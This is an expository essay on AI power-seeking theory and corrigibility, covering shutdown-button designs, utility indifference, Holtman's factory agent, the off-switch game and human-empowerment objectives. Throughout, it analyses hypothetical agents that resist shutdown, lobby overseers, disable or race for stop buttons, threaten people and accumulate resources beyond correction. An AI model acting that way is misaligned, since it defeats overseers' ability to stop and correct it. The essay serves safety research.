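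The same reasoning applies to a room with a vase. Breaking the vase strictly reduces the available options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away, even without a penalty for doing so. But this reasoning also implies that an optimal agent will tend to resist being switched off.

The theorems have less to do with accumulation. They apply most clearly when each option closes off the end states of the other, as with an off switch or a one-time offer. A key that can still be picked up tomorrow does not create such a choice. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, by extrapolation, that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also show that the action leading to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their environments, one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with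 a power of 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3. Extra end states do not help an agent that already knows it can reach the best one sooner by taking the second action.

The results also assume an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely find. Turner's dissertation extends the results to many other decision-making procedures and shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

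### Possible goals and likely goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. A theorem about keeping options open supports at most the second claim, but the argument for catastrophe needs the third.

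Thorstad's most serious objection is that counting the rearranged goals predicts behaviour only if training could easily have produced any of them. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but nobody would conclude that the person narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most rearrangements criminal without making the person any more dangerous. In 2024, Thorstad had made the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, although people want to know what will happen given the choices designers make. Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that a goal without bad incentives may still be hard to specify.

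Thorstad also objects by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about it. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same must accept that the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would want, which also removes the support for the prediction about the off switch.

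Thorstad is less convincing on how present systems behave, because a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence about what it does as an agent. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. But agents in the tests of tool choice took more authority than their tasks needed, though not nearly enough to threaten anyone's control of the world.

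Tarsney's framework avoids some of these problems, since it uses decision trees and allows any ranking of outcomes. But it still treats an agent's goals as random, which is not enough to rank every pair of positions by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and faces equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one does better in the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position is more powerful for agents in general, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. Oberman (2026), in *Individual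 Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls the assumed distribution over goals the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems. Oberman's own ordering doesn't assume a distribution, but it cannot rank a rich person who is housebound against a poor one who can travel.

The prediction is firmest in the extreme case, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could not do better in any other position, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore expects most agents with a good chance of near-absolute control to be tempted by power, but expects the argument to be much less informative about agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky. Gallow also starts from random goals and finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but none towards resources or survival as such. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow added that an opposing bias favours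 plans that leave less to chance, and that it is hard to tell which bias will outweigh the other.

These objections weaken the case for keeping options as much as the case for gathering them. Someone who doubts that trained agents will resist shutdown to avoid the dead end of being switched off has the same reason to doubt that they will leave the vase intact.

### Humanity's ability to steer

The moral version of the argument explicitly favours gaining ability. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people may be badly mistaken about what is ultimately valuable. If so, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly. Extinction would end humanity's chance to learn what is valuable, as well as its options. Bostrom wants a future humanity that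 has great powers and tends to use them wisely.

The argument depends heavily on the last part. In the dam example, the government always makes the better choice once it knows the answer. Suppose that it does so only with probability *q*, and otherwise does the opposite, destroying a valley worth 16 for a dam worth 9, or preserving a valley worth nothing. The wrong choices average 4.5, so waiting is worth

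12.5*q* + 4.5(1 − *q*) = 4.5 + 8*q*

This exceeds 10 only if *q* is above 0.6875. With less reliable successors, the government should give up the option and build now.

People who worry about future suffering object to Bostrom on similar grounds. Humanity may most need to change course in futures where cruel or reckless people are in charge, and those people are the least likely to use that option well. Thorstad notes that some philosophers go further and deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, partly because our descendants might suffer. But someone who wants humanity to survive can still accept the objection about who is in charge and conclude that improving judgement should come before increasing power. Bostrom's argument allows that order, since it counts recognising value as part of the ability to steer.

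### When a shorter menu is better

The rule that a free option does no harm assumes that the person who values the menu also makes the final choice, and will choose well. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer drop this assumption. Their value for a menu is

*V*(*A*) = the maximum of [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] over *x* in *A* − the maximum of *v*(*y*) over *y* in *A*

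where *u* is how good an option is on reflection and *v* is how tempting it is. Let an apple have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and a cake *u* = 2 and *v* = 2. A menu with only the apple is worth 5. Adding the cake reduces this to 5 − 2 = 3, although the diner still eats the apple, because resisting the cake takes effort. A sensible diner would pay to keep the cake off the menu.

An option can also harm the person who has it because of how others respond to it, as Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a machine is worth 100 to a buyer and 40 to its seller, and open bargaining would lead to a price of 70. If the buyer makes it impossible to pay more than 50, the seller does better to accept 50 than to lose the sale. The buyer gains 20 by giving up the option to pay more. This works only if the seller believes the limit and has not already made a similar commitment. The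 menu formula leaves this effect out because it treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed.

An AI agent could gain from visible limits in the same way. If everyone in an office can see that a robot cannot open the server room, they may let it work unsupervised in the rest of the building. If it could open every door, they might not let it in at all. But the agent has this reason to accept limits only while it needs people's permission.

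The temptation model also fits the relation between designers and an agent whose goal may be wrong. The designers set the menu, like the diner planning ahead, and something else makes the choice. Suppose a new ability is worth *g* to the designers if the agent's goal is right and costs them *L* if it is wrong, and let *e* be the probability that it is wrong. They should want the agent to have the ability only if

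(1 − *e*)*g* > *eL*, or equivalently *e* < *g*/(*g* + *L*)

When *g* is 1 and *L* is 50, the chance of a wrong goal must be below about 2%. Greater abilities will often fail this test by a wider margin, because extra power can help only so much with a modest task, while the possible harm keeps growing. The agent leaves *e* out of its own calculation because it takes its goal to be the right one. Uncertainty about its next task does not lead it to include *e*, because it still expects to use every option well.

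The same calculation undermines the case for the lower limit if the limit protects only the agent. When the agent's goal is wrong, the designers benefit when its abilities fall, unless they lose the same abilities themselves or need the agent to do a corrected task afterwards. They want the robot to spare the vase because someone else may want to use it.

Designers should therefore value an agent's options only as far as they expect to benefit from how it uses them. But the value of those options to the agent affects how hard each limit is to enforce. An agent that expects further tasks already has some reason to avoid losing abilities, so a lower limit requires little that it would not do anyway, while an upper limit has to outweigh whatever the agent expects to gain by exceeding it.

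## Do corrigibility proposals limit what an agent gathers before it is corrected?

A designer who doubts that an upper limit will hold can instead let the agent gain power but make sure people can stop it. A corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Most corrigibility proposals protect the stop button but don't limit what the agent gathers before anyone presses it. The best-studied method, utility indifference, also removes a reason for restraint that an ordinary agent would have.

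### Five conditions for a shutdown button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This would not make the AI behave, because a sufficiently clever one would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

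Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a problem about an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function (the score that the agent maximises) that meets five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
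- Otherwise, it maximises its normal task.

The first four conditions keep the shutdown button working. The fourth restricts the kind of machine the agent may build but not the number, so an agent with ten thousand obedient robots meets it. Only the fifth condition, that the agent maximise its task, affects how much the agent gathers. It favours gathering more, because the agent will build more robots if they would help with the task.

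Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties for misdeeds such as deceiving the programmers or building agents without shutdown buttons. They thought this generally unsatisfactory, because the agent would still have an incentive to do what the penalty forbids and would search for ways of doing it that the definition missed. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The same objection applies to a penalty on gaining power. But indifference, the method they examined most closely, removes only the agent's incentive to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, and leaves its incentive to gather resources unchanged.

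### Ten or twelve

Let *U*ₙ score the normal task and *U*ₛ score shutting down properly. An indifferent agent earns *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it earns *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where *a* is the action it took beforehand and

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

Here E is the expected value. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so the agent expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will.

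In a hypothetical example, an agent works for two periods, and people may press the button between them. It can either work with what it has or spend the first period collecting machines and data.

| What the agent does first | Output, period 1 | Output, period 2, if nobody presses | Total, if nobody presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with what it has | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Gathers resources | 0 | 12 | 12 |

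Let *p* be the probability that the shutdown button is pressed. An ordinary agent counts only what it expects to produce, so working is worth 5 + 5(1 − *p*) and gathering is worth 12(1 − *p*). It gathers only if *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%. The indifferent agent values the shutdown branch as if it had kept running, so for any *p* below 1 it compares 10 for working with 12 for gathering. It therefore gathers even when *p* is 0.9, although gathering would then produce 1.2 on average and working would produce 5.5.

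People can't deter the indifferent agent from gathering either. Suppose gathering would alarm them and raise the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9. An ordinary agent then compares 9.5 for working with 1.2 for gathering, and works. The indifferent agent still compares 10 with 12, and gathers. The ordinary agent might instead hide its gathering or disable the button, which is the problem indifference was meant to solve. But resistance and deterrence both depend on the agent caring about *p*, so a correction that removes the agent's reason to resist also removes the deterrent.

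Risk also does little to deter the agent. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. By building a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the agent raises the value it assigns to the toss from 5 to 10, because heads is now the only outcome in which the button isn't pressed. The same method works for a risky scheme to gather resources. If the scheme has a one in ten chance of yielding 12, and the agent arranges its own shutdown whenever the scheme fails, the formula values the scheme at 12, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 10.

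Under indifference, the correction term rises with the agent's prospects, so an agent that wins the lottery is as willing to be switched off afterwards as it was before. This is an advantage over a fixed reward for shutting down, which would look worse as the agent grew richer. But the machines an agent gathers may not shut down when it does. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery halts when someone presses the button. So an indifferent agent may end up with a great deal of equipment that the button does not stop.

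### A car factory with a lower limit

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tries to repair this and tests the repairs in a simulated car factory. The agent gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people decide that petrol car production should stop and press a button. After that, the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. An ordinary agent diverts some of its production into lobbying them to wait. A version of the indifference correction stops the lobbying.

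The agent also invests in capacity that it never uses. In one run, it gets the chance in the sixth step to rebuild its assembly line to make 20 petrol cars per step instead of 10. The agent loses a full step of production while rebuilding, and people press the button as soon as the rebuilding ends. It predicts exactly when they will press the button but rebuilds the line anyway. Holtman explains that the time of the press "will play no role whatsoever" in what the agent invests in, and calls this a side effect of making it corrigible.

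Holtman also noticed that the agent neglected the equipment it would need after the press. If some process was going to destroy its ability to build electric cars, it would not give up even one petrol car to prevent that. Holtman therefore added a sixth condition, that the agent must maintain whatever it needs for minimally successful shutdown behaviour, and a term to enforce it:

charge = 10,000 if *V*(shutdown goal) < 5, and 0 otherwise

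This is a lower limit on attainable value, and it succeeds in making the agent give up the car. It would be unfair to call the lack of a matching upper limit an oversight, because nobody minds if an agent is too good at shutting down. An upper limit would have to refer to some other goal, which Holtman would have had to choose.

Another of Holtman's variants multiplies the indifference correction by 0.9, so that what happens after the press slightly affects the agent's earlier choices. This stopped the agent from building a second production line that nobody could switch off, but it also brought back a weak incentive to lobby. In the two-period example, if the correction is multiplied by *k* and shutdown is otherwise worth 0, the agent gathers whenever (1 − *k*)*p* is below 2/7. With a 90% chance of a press, *k* has to fall to about 0.68 before the agent chooses to work. At that point it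 has almost a third of an ordinary agent's incentive to avoid the button, which is a large drawback for restraint in a single case.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) does set an upper limit on an agent's power. The agent chooses its actions by planning in an imaginary world where its stop button has no effect, then performs the same actions in the real one. Besides the button, it has an automatic interlock that stops it when its expected score under its best plan exceeds a set maximum. Holtman treats this score as a measure of power, whether the power comes from intelligence or possessions. Holtman worries that an agent might grow so fast that people could not press the button in time.

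The interlock is the clearest exception among these proposals, but it only stops the agent when its score exceeds a maximum. The imaginary world doesn't contain the interlock, so the agent has no direct reason to disable it, but also no reason to stay under the maximum. And since the score measures attainable value, it includes gains that the agent has only planned. In the two-period example, the score is 12 from the start. A maximum of 11 stops the agent before it has gathered anything or done any work, while a maximum of 13 lets it gather freely. Holtman's 2021 paper also describes an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it never invests in a capability that pays off later than that. This restrains slow accumulation but not quick gains.

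### Asking permission

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give an agent a reason to accept supervision. A robot that is unsure how much a person will like some action can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 5 on average if the person allows the action only when it is good. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the person's decision depends on information the robot lacks.

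The game keeps one decision open for the person but gives the robot nothing to gather. If it included extra resources that doubled the scale of whatever the robot did next, waiting would be worth 10. A robot that fully intended to ask permission would then prefer to gather the resources first, as with menus of options.

Holtman notes that the game also covers an off switch held by an operator who may be irrational. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*, and the robot still prefers it to acting alone when *e* is below 37.5%. Doubling the scale doesn't change that threshold, but each bad action the person lets through causes a loss of 12 instead of 6.

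Gathering information is worse, because it weakens the robot's reason to defer. Once the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it will defer only to a person who errs less than about 0.6% of the time. Soares and colleagues describe how this kind of learning could go wrong in an agent that is uncertain about its goal but built to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants do that better, and would then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

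### Agents that ignore how long they will run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time. Such an agent would rather make ten cars than five before shutdown on Tuesday, but it has no preference between shutdown on Tuesday and shutdown on Friday. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of outcomes. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability of each shutdown time. It therefore has no reason to resist shutdown if doing so would use any resources.

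This proposal treats gathering a little differently from indifference. With fixed weights, the agent takes a weighted sum of how well it would do if shutdown came early and how well it would do if shutdown came late. In the two-period example, working is worth 5 in a short run and 10 in a long one, while gathering is worth 0 and 12. With equal weights, working scores 7.5 and gathering scores 6, and the agent gathers only if the weight on the long run is above 5/7. The agent may therefore reject an investment that would turn out very badly after an early shutdown. But the weights are not the real probabilities, so if the weight on the long run is 0.8, the agent gathers even when people are almost certain to stop it after the first period.

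Thornley and colleagues first tested the training method in 2024, in gridworlds with coins to collect and a button that postpones the end of the episode. The reward encourages agents to vary the episode length they choose from one attempt to the next, and to collect as large a share as they can of the coins available at that length. The agents learned to do both, and later tests extended the method to larger neural networks and language models. Agents in the gridworlds score well on usefulness by gathering as much as they can in the time, but the coins are the goal of the task and don't help an agent get more coins. The gridworld tests therefore don't show whether the method encourages or limits the accumulation of resources.

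### Correction as the goal, and correction at the top of a list

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that designers should make corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would aim to keep its principal, the person it answers to, able to find and fix its flaws. It would do ordinary tasks because the principal asked for them. This removes the fifth condition of Soares and colleagues, so the agent has no separate reason to gather whatever helps the task.

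An agent that cares only about its principal's control still has reason to gather whatever helps the principal correct it, including resources to guard that control against thieves, hackers and accidents. Two earlier results suggest how far this might go. Holtman gave one version of the factory agent a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, which raised the bribe needed to corrupt it from about 6 extra cars to about 5,006. But Holtman warns that in a richer world, too high a penalty would lead the agent to build elaborate defences against things like meteorites. Soares and colleagues reject the instruction to preserve shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because an agent could spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Harms's agent might avoid such excesses if it also understood that they make its principal's job harder. That understanding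 would have to come from the meaning of "able to correct", and Harms has since criticised the formal measure that was supposed to capture that meaning.

Aran Nayebi's 2025 proposal builds a limit on gathering directly into the agent's values. It ranks five values: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. Large gaps between the weights make each value outweigh all those below it. The low-impact term extends AUP to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. If the term penalizes gains as AUP does, even a small penalty for gathering outweighs the 2 extra units of output in the two-period example.

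Applied strictly, such a ranking would also favour idleness, because AUP penalizes most useful actions but not doing nothing, and the low-impact term would always outweigh the task. A person's instruction can override this preference for idleness, since deference ranks higher, but the same instruction could override the limit on gathering. The term would also share AUP's problems with subagents and with gains that arrive one step later. Nayebi proves that the ranking tolerates some error in learning the values, but also that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary agent is safe after someone has hacked it, although verification is possible over a fixed number of steps.

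### What a button is worth against a larger agent

Even if one of these designs works and the button still stops the agent, the protection it gives depends on how powerful the agent has become by the time someone wants to press it.

In Holtman's factory, the corrected agent leaves the button alone if disabling it would reduce that step's production by 1%. The agent is indifferent if disabling the button has no effect on production, and it either disables the button or presses it if disabling it would raise production by 1%. Any net loss of production is therefore enough to deter the agent, so it does not become more tempted just because it has the resources to attack the button. But a larger agent has more projects that could benefit from removing the button for some unrelated reason. For example, an agent expanding its factory may want the land under the control centre. Holtman advises making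 the button take a lot of resources to defeat, for example by having a remote centre send regular messages, signed with a secret key, that permit the agent to keep operating.

The 2021 design has a similar weakness. Holtman describes an agent that considers threatening people until they help it make paperclips. The agent may work out that the threat is more effective if it first blocks access to the stop button. Trying this is pointless if people would always reach the button first, but it may become the best opening move if the agent has a good chance of winning that race. Any proposal that protects the button without limiting the agent's growth lets those odds change while the agent runs.

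Even when a shutdown button works, it may leave most of what the agent has gathered in place. In Holtman's 2021 design, a stopped agent does nothing from then on. Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for an agent that has begun to construct a building. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days, and a rule that requires it to dispose of dangerous material could go wrong in unforeseen ways.

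### Telling the agent to give things back

Supporters of corrigibility can reasonably reply that a correctable agent does not need a built-in limit on resources, because people can tell it to stop gathering or to return what it has. People can also set a limit once they learn what a sensible one would be, which the designer of an impact penalty cannot do. Holtman argues for layers of protection, saying that corrigibility lets people fix loopholes in a goal, but that designers should still make the goal as safe as they can because people might not survive the discovery of a loophole.

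The reply works only if people notice the agent's growth in time. If an agent's holdings double every week, they will be about a third larger after three days and almost twenty times larger after thirty. People also have to recognise the growth as a problem. An agent that has gathered a lot will often be doing its job better than ever, so its owners may not want to interrupt it.

It also needs gains that the agent can reverse. The agent can return money and rented servers fairly easily, but it can't easily give back knowledge or undo the reliance of a thousand businesses on a service it runs. In Holtman's example, the factory agent starts and subsidises a hobby club where people meet to build petrol engines for its cars. After the stop button is pressed, the agent can end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their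 own money.

An indifferent agent has no reason to prefer gains that people can reverse. Suppose it can rent servers on a contract that people could cancel, or get the same servers slightly more cheaply in a way that nobody can undo. Whether people can undo the deal matters only after someone presses the button, so by the theorem about heavy machinery the agent takes the cheaper servers.

Holtman's lower limit suggests a partial remedy. If the shutdown goal included returning what the agent had gathered, a penalty for being unable to achieve that goal would apply whenever the agent took something it could not give back. A rule against weakness would then restrain one kind of empowerment. It would not penalize gains the agent could reverse, however large, and somebody would have to define "what the agent had gathered" well enough to cover the hobby club.

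### Rules for present systems

The companies that build today's models mostly write their requirements in ordinary language and train the models to follow them. The requirements cover what a model gathers, though usually by a different standard from the one for damage.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for special caution about potentially destructive actions during autonomous work, and says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. It also calls for the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. The first rule concerns what an action does, while the second concerns who permitted it, so a model that requests a little more access each day, and gets it, complies. The rule about power is reasonable for an assistant whose users are paying attention, but it sets no upper limit on the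 model's abilities.

Versions of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, from late 2025 are more explicit about accumulation than Anthropic's text. They forbid models to pursue self-preservation, escape from shutdown, or the accumulation of things like computing power, data and credentials as ends in themselves. The agent in the two-period example doesn't break that rule, because it gathers resources as a means to its task. Other passages partly cover this case by requiring agents to stay within an agreed scope, which can include spending limits, and to control side effects.

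Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, bars the company's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The code centres on human control and is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The first ban protects people's ability to shut a model down, and the second should help them notice when to do so. Neither limits what a model gathers openly. THE Journal (September 2026), in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would stop a model from taking access that the rules deny it, but the people who set its permissions still decide how much it may gather.

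## What changes if the protected options are people's and not the agent's?

Most of the penalties described so far measure what the agent can do, and most of the shutdown designs protect only people's ability to press a button. A designer could instead protect people's abilities in general by setting a lower limit on their power. If people and an AI compete for a fixed stock of something, this lower limit also puts an upper limit on the AI's power.

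### Sixty units out of a hundred

Suppose the world contains 100 units of computing power. People hold 60, and a rule requires them to keep at least 60. The AI can then hold at most 40, although the rule doesn't mention the AI. If new data centres raise the total to 1,000 and people still hold 60, the AI can hold 940 without breaking the rule. The most it can hold has risen from two-thirds of what people hold to almost sixteen times as much.

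A rule about shares works better. If people must keep 60% of the total, the AI can hold at most 400 of the 1,000 units. But that is still ten times what it had before, which matters if some dangerous project needs a certain amount of computing power rather than a share of the total.

Computing power, land and electricity are rival, meaning that one holder's use leaves less for everyone else. Knowledge is mostly non-rival, since an AI that learns chemistry doesn't leave anyone else knowing less of it. Gaining knowledge therefore doesn't by itself trigger a lower limit on people's power. The limit takes effect only if the AI's use of that knowledge would leave people able to do less.

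Measuring people's abilities helps with subagents. People locked out of a supply room lose as much whether the agent or a second machine locked the door. The designer doesn't have to decide what counts as a subagent, though somebody still has to predict what people could achieve in a world that contains it. A stepwise baseline would still miss whatever the subagent did while the agent was idle.

### With the AI on or off

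In 2020 Turner proposed a condition of this kind, called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves people no worse off at any of them. For every goal *P* in the set,

*V*ₚ(on) ≥ *V*ₚ(off)

Here *V*ₚ is how well people would do at *P*, given how the AI behaves and the plan people would actually follow if *P* were their goal. Unlike attainable value, it doesn't assume that people find the best plan.

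In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can get doughnuts or dogs. If the person switches it on, the AI picks pancakes, doughnuts or dogs. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs anyone who prefers doughnuts or dogs, and one that always picks doughnuts obstructs anyone who prefers dogs. No fixed choice suits everyone, so the AI can satisfy the condition only if the outcome depends on what the person does. Turner uses the same idea to detect manipulation. If a shopper asks an AI for advice and ends up with blue shoes whatever they originally wanted, the AI has probably manipulated them.

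Neither non-obstruction nor corrigibility guarantees the other. An AI that never resists correction can still obstruct people if it acts too fast for them to correct it. Conversely, if an AI hides, replaces the little energy it used and later destroys itself, it obstructs nobody, even if nobody could have corrected it.

Turner offered this as a way to think about designs, since nobody can write down what people would do for every possible goal. Its comparison with a world in which the AI is off matters most for accumulation, because it protects people against losses without entitling them to any of the growth. If people would hold 60 units in that world, an AI with 940 units passes as long as it leaves them able to do what they could have done with 60.

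### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Stavrianos, working with Turner, studied the fixed-stock case as a game between several players. Each player has a goal drawn at random, and

power of player *i* = the average, over *i*'s possible goals, of the highest expected reward *i* could get, given how the others play

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same total *c* in every outcome. Stavrianos proves that the players' powers then add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making the best reply to the others. This follows because a player's power is the most they could have received, which is never less than what they do receive, and what the players receive adds up to *c*.

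Even with a fixed stock, the inequality means that a lower limit on people's power sets an exact upper limit on the AI's power only if neither side is making mistakes that the other could exploit. Suppose a person hides a coin in one hand and an AI guesses which, with 1 point for the winner. If both choose at random, each has a power of 0.5. If the person always uses the left hand while the AI keeps guessing at random, the person's power is still 0.5, because no choice of hand would improve the odds. But the AI's power is now 1, since it could win every time by guessing left. A rule that the person's power must be at least 0.5 is met in both cases.

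Stavrianos predicts from the theorem that as agents become more skilled, they stop leaving openings for each other, the total falls towards *c*, and one agent's gain in power increasingly means another's loss. At the opposite extreme, where all players have the same rewards, Stavrianos suspects that everyone can have their best-case power at once. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats these as limiting cases and hypothesises a general relationship between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce power is. If that is right, protecting people's power restricts an AI most when its goals oppose theirs, which is when they most need protection. But the theorem assumes a fixed total, so it doesn't support the same conclusion for an AI that makes the total grow.

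### Rewarding an AI for people's power

A more ambitious approach is to make people's power the AI's whole objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a robot that neither knows nor guesses what people currently want. It has a list of things they might want, each represented as a set of states of the world, and it estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that a person would achieve goal *g* if they tried. The person's power in bits is

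*W* = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals *g*, of *V*(*g*)²

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, can reach any one of the four outcomes with probability at most 1/2. Squaring that probability gives 1/4, so this person's power is log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. The squaring makes the robot prefer to give people reliable options.

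The estimates allow for human error, so adding options can lower a person's power by making mistakes more likely. This addresses the problem of the customer who didn't want forty calling plans. In one simple case, the best number of options is roughly *e*ᵝ − 1, where *β* describes how accurately the person chooses, so the robot would offer about 19 options if *β* were 3.

Heitzig and Potham add up 1/*X* for each person, where *X* is the sum inside the logarithm, and the robot tries to keep this total low. If two people have two sure options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single sure option, that person's term rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however many options the other person gains. The robot therefore can't justify the loss by giving one other person more options.

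Under the 2025 paper's objective, an agent could justify leaving one person with a single option by giving two others more. The objective adds up 1/*X* for each person, where *X* is their number of options, and a lower total is better. Three people with two options each give a total of 1.5. If one drops to a single option while the others rise to eight each, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formulas from explicit axioms and states the exact limit. If each term is 1/*X* raised to the power *ξ* and everyone starts with two options, no gains to 2^*ξ* − 1 other people can make up for reducing one person to a single option. Protecting one person against gains to everyone else on Earth would take a *ξ* of about 33, whereas the 2025 paper uses 1.

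The 2025 paper tests the objective in a small gridworld with one robot and one person behind a locked door. The robot treats every open square as somewhere the person might want to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. That last step is encouraging because nobody told the robot to keep the doorway clear. But the test includes only one person and nothing the robot could accumulate for itself, so it is weak evidence of how such a robot would behave if it could become much stronger than the people it helps.

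The robot's own power doesn't appear anywhere in the objective. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it may acquire more power than it gives people, for example by doing research and sharing the results, some of which only the robot can understand. They also list several other possible side effects:

- The gap in power between individual people and AI systems may grow.
- The robot may give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less well.
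- It may move power from some people to others, or from one time to another.
- It will usually disable a button that would destroy it, and sometimes one that would only pause it.

The 2026 paper finds that the robot usually leaves its pause button working, since a pause is temporary and being able to pause the robot is itself an option for the person. The robot may disable the button if the person is likely to use it, or if the person has much more power with the robot's help than without it. So the more people depend on the robot, the stronger its reason to prevent them from stopping it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might at some point start acting randomly or even reducing people's power, which would give it a reason to keep them from depending on it.

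They doubt that all of these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases people's total power by the robot's measure. This reply is fair for research that only the robot understands, but weak for the pause button, because people may want to press it precisely when that measure is wrong.

The 2026 paper also mentions using the measure as a constraint on some other objective, which could require long-term human power to stay above its starting level or never decrease. The second rule is stricter than a fixed 60 units, since people would keep whatever they gained. But the rule doesn't require them to gain anything, and Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy.

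### The people an assistant isn't helping

An assistant usually works for one person, and helping that person can leave someone else worse off. Yang and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere when reached, and boxes can block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment, measured here by how much information the user's actions provide about the state three steps later. They trained others to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective included the bystander.

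A bystander counted as disempowered if their empowerment over the episode was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in the 100 layouts generated for each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
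| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability didn't always make things worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that could move any box got in the bystander's way less often because it had more ways to help the user. The power to freeze the bystander for three steps made a large difference only to the assistants that inferred goals, which used it to keep the bystander away from the user. The assistants that maximised empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random, and the researchers think this removed the incentive to freeze the bystander.

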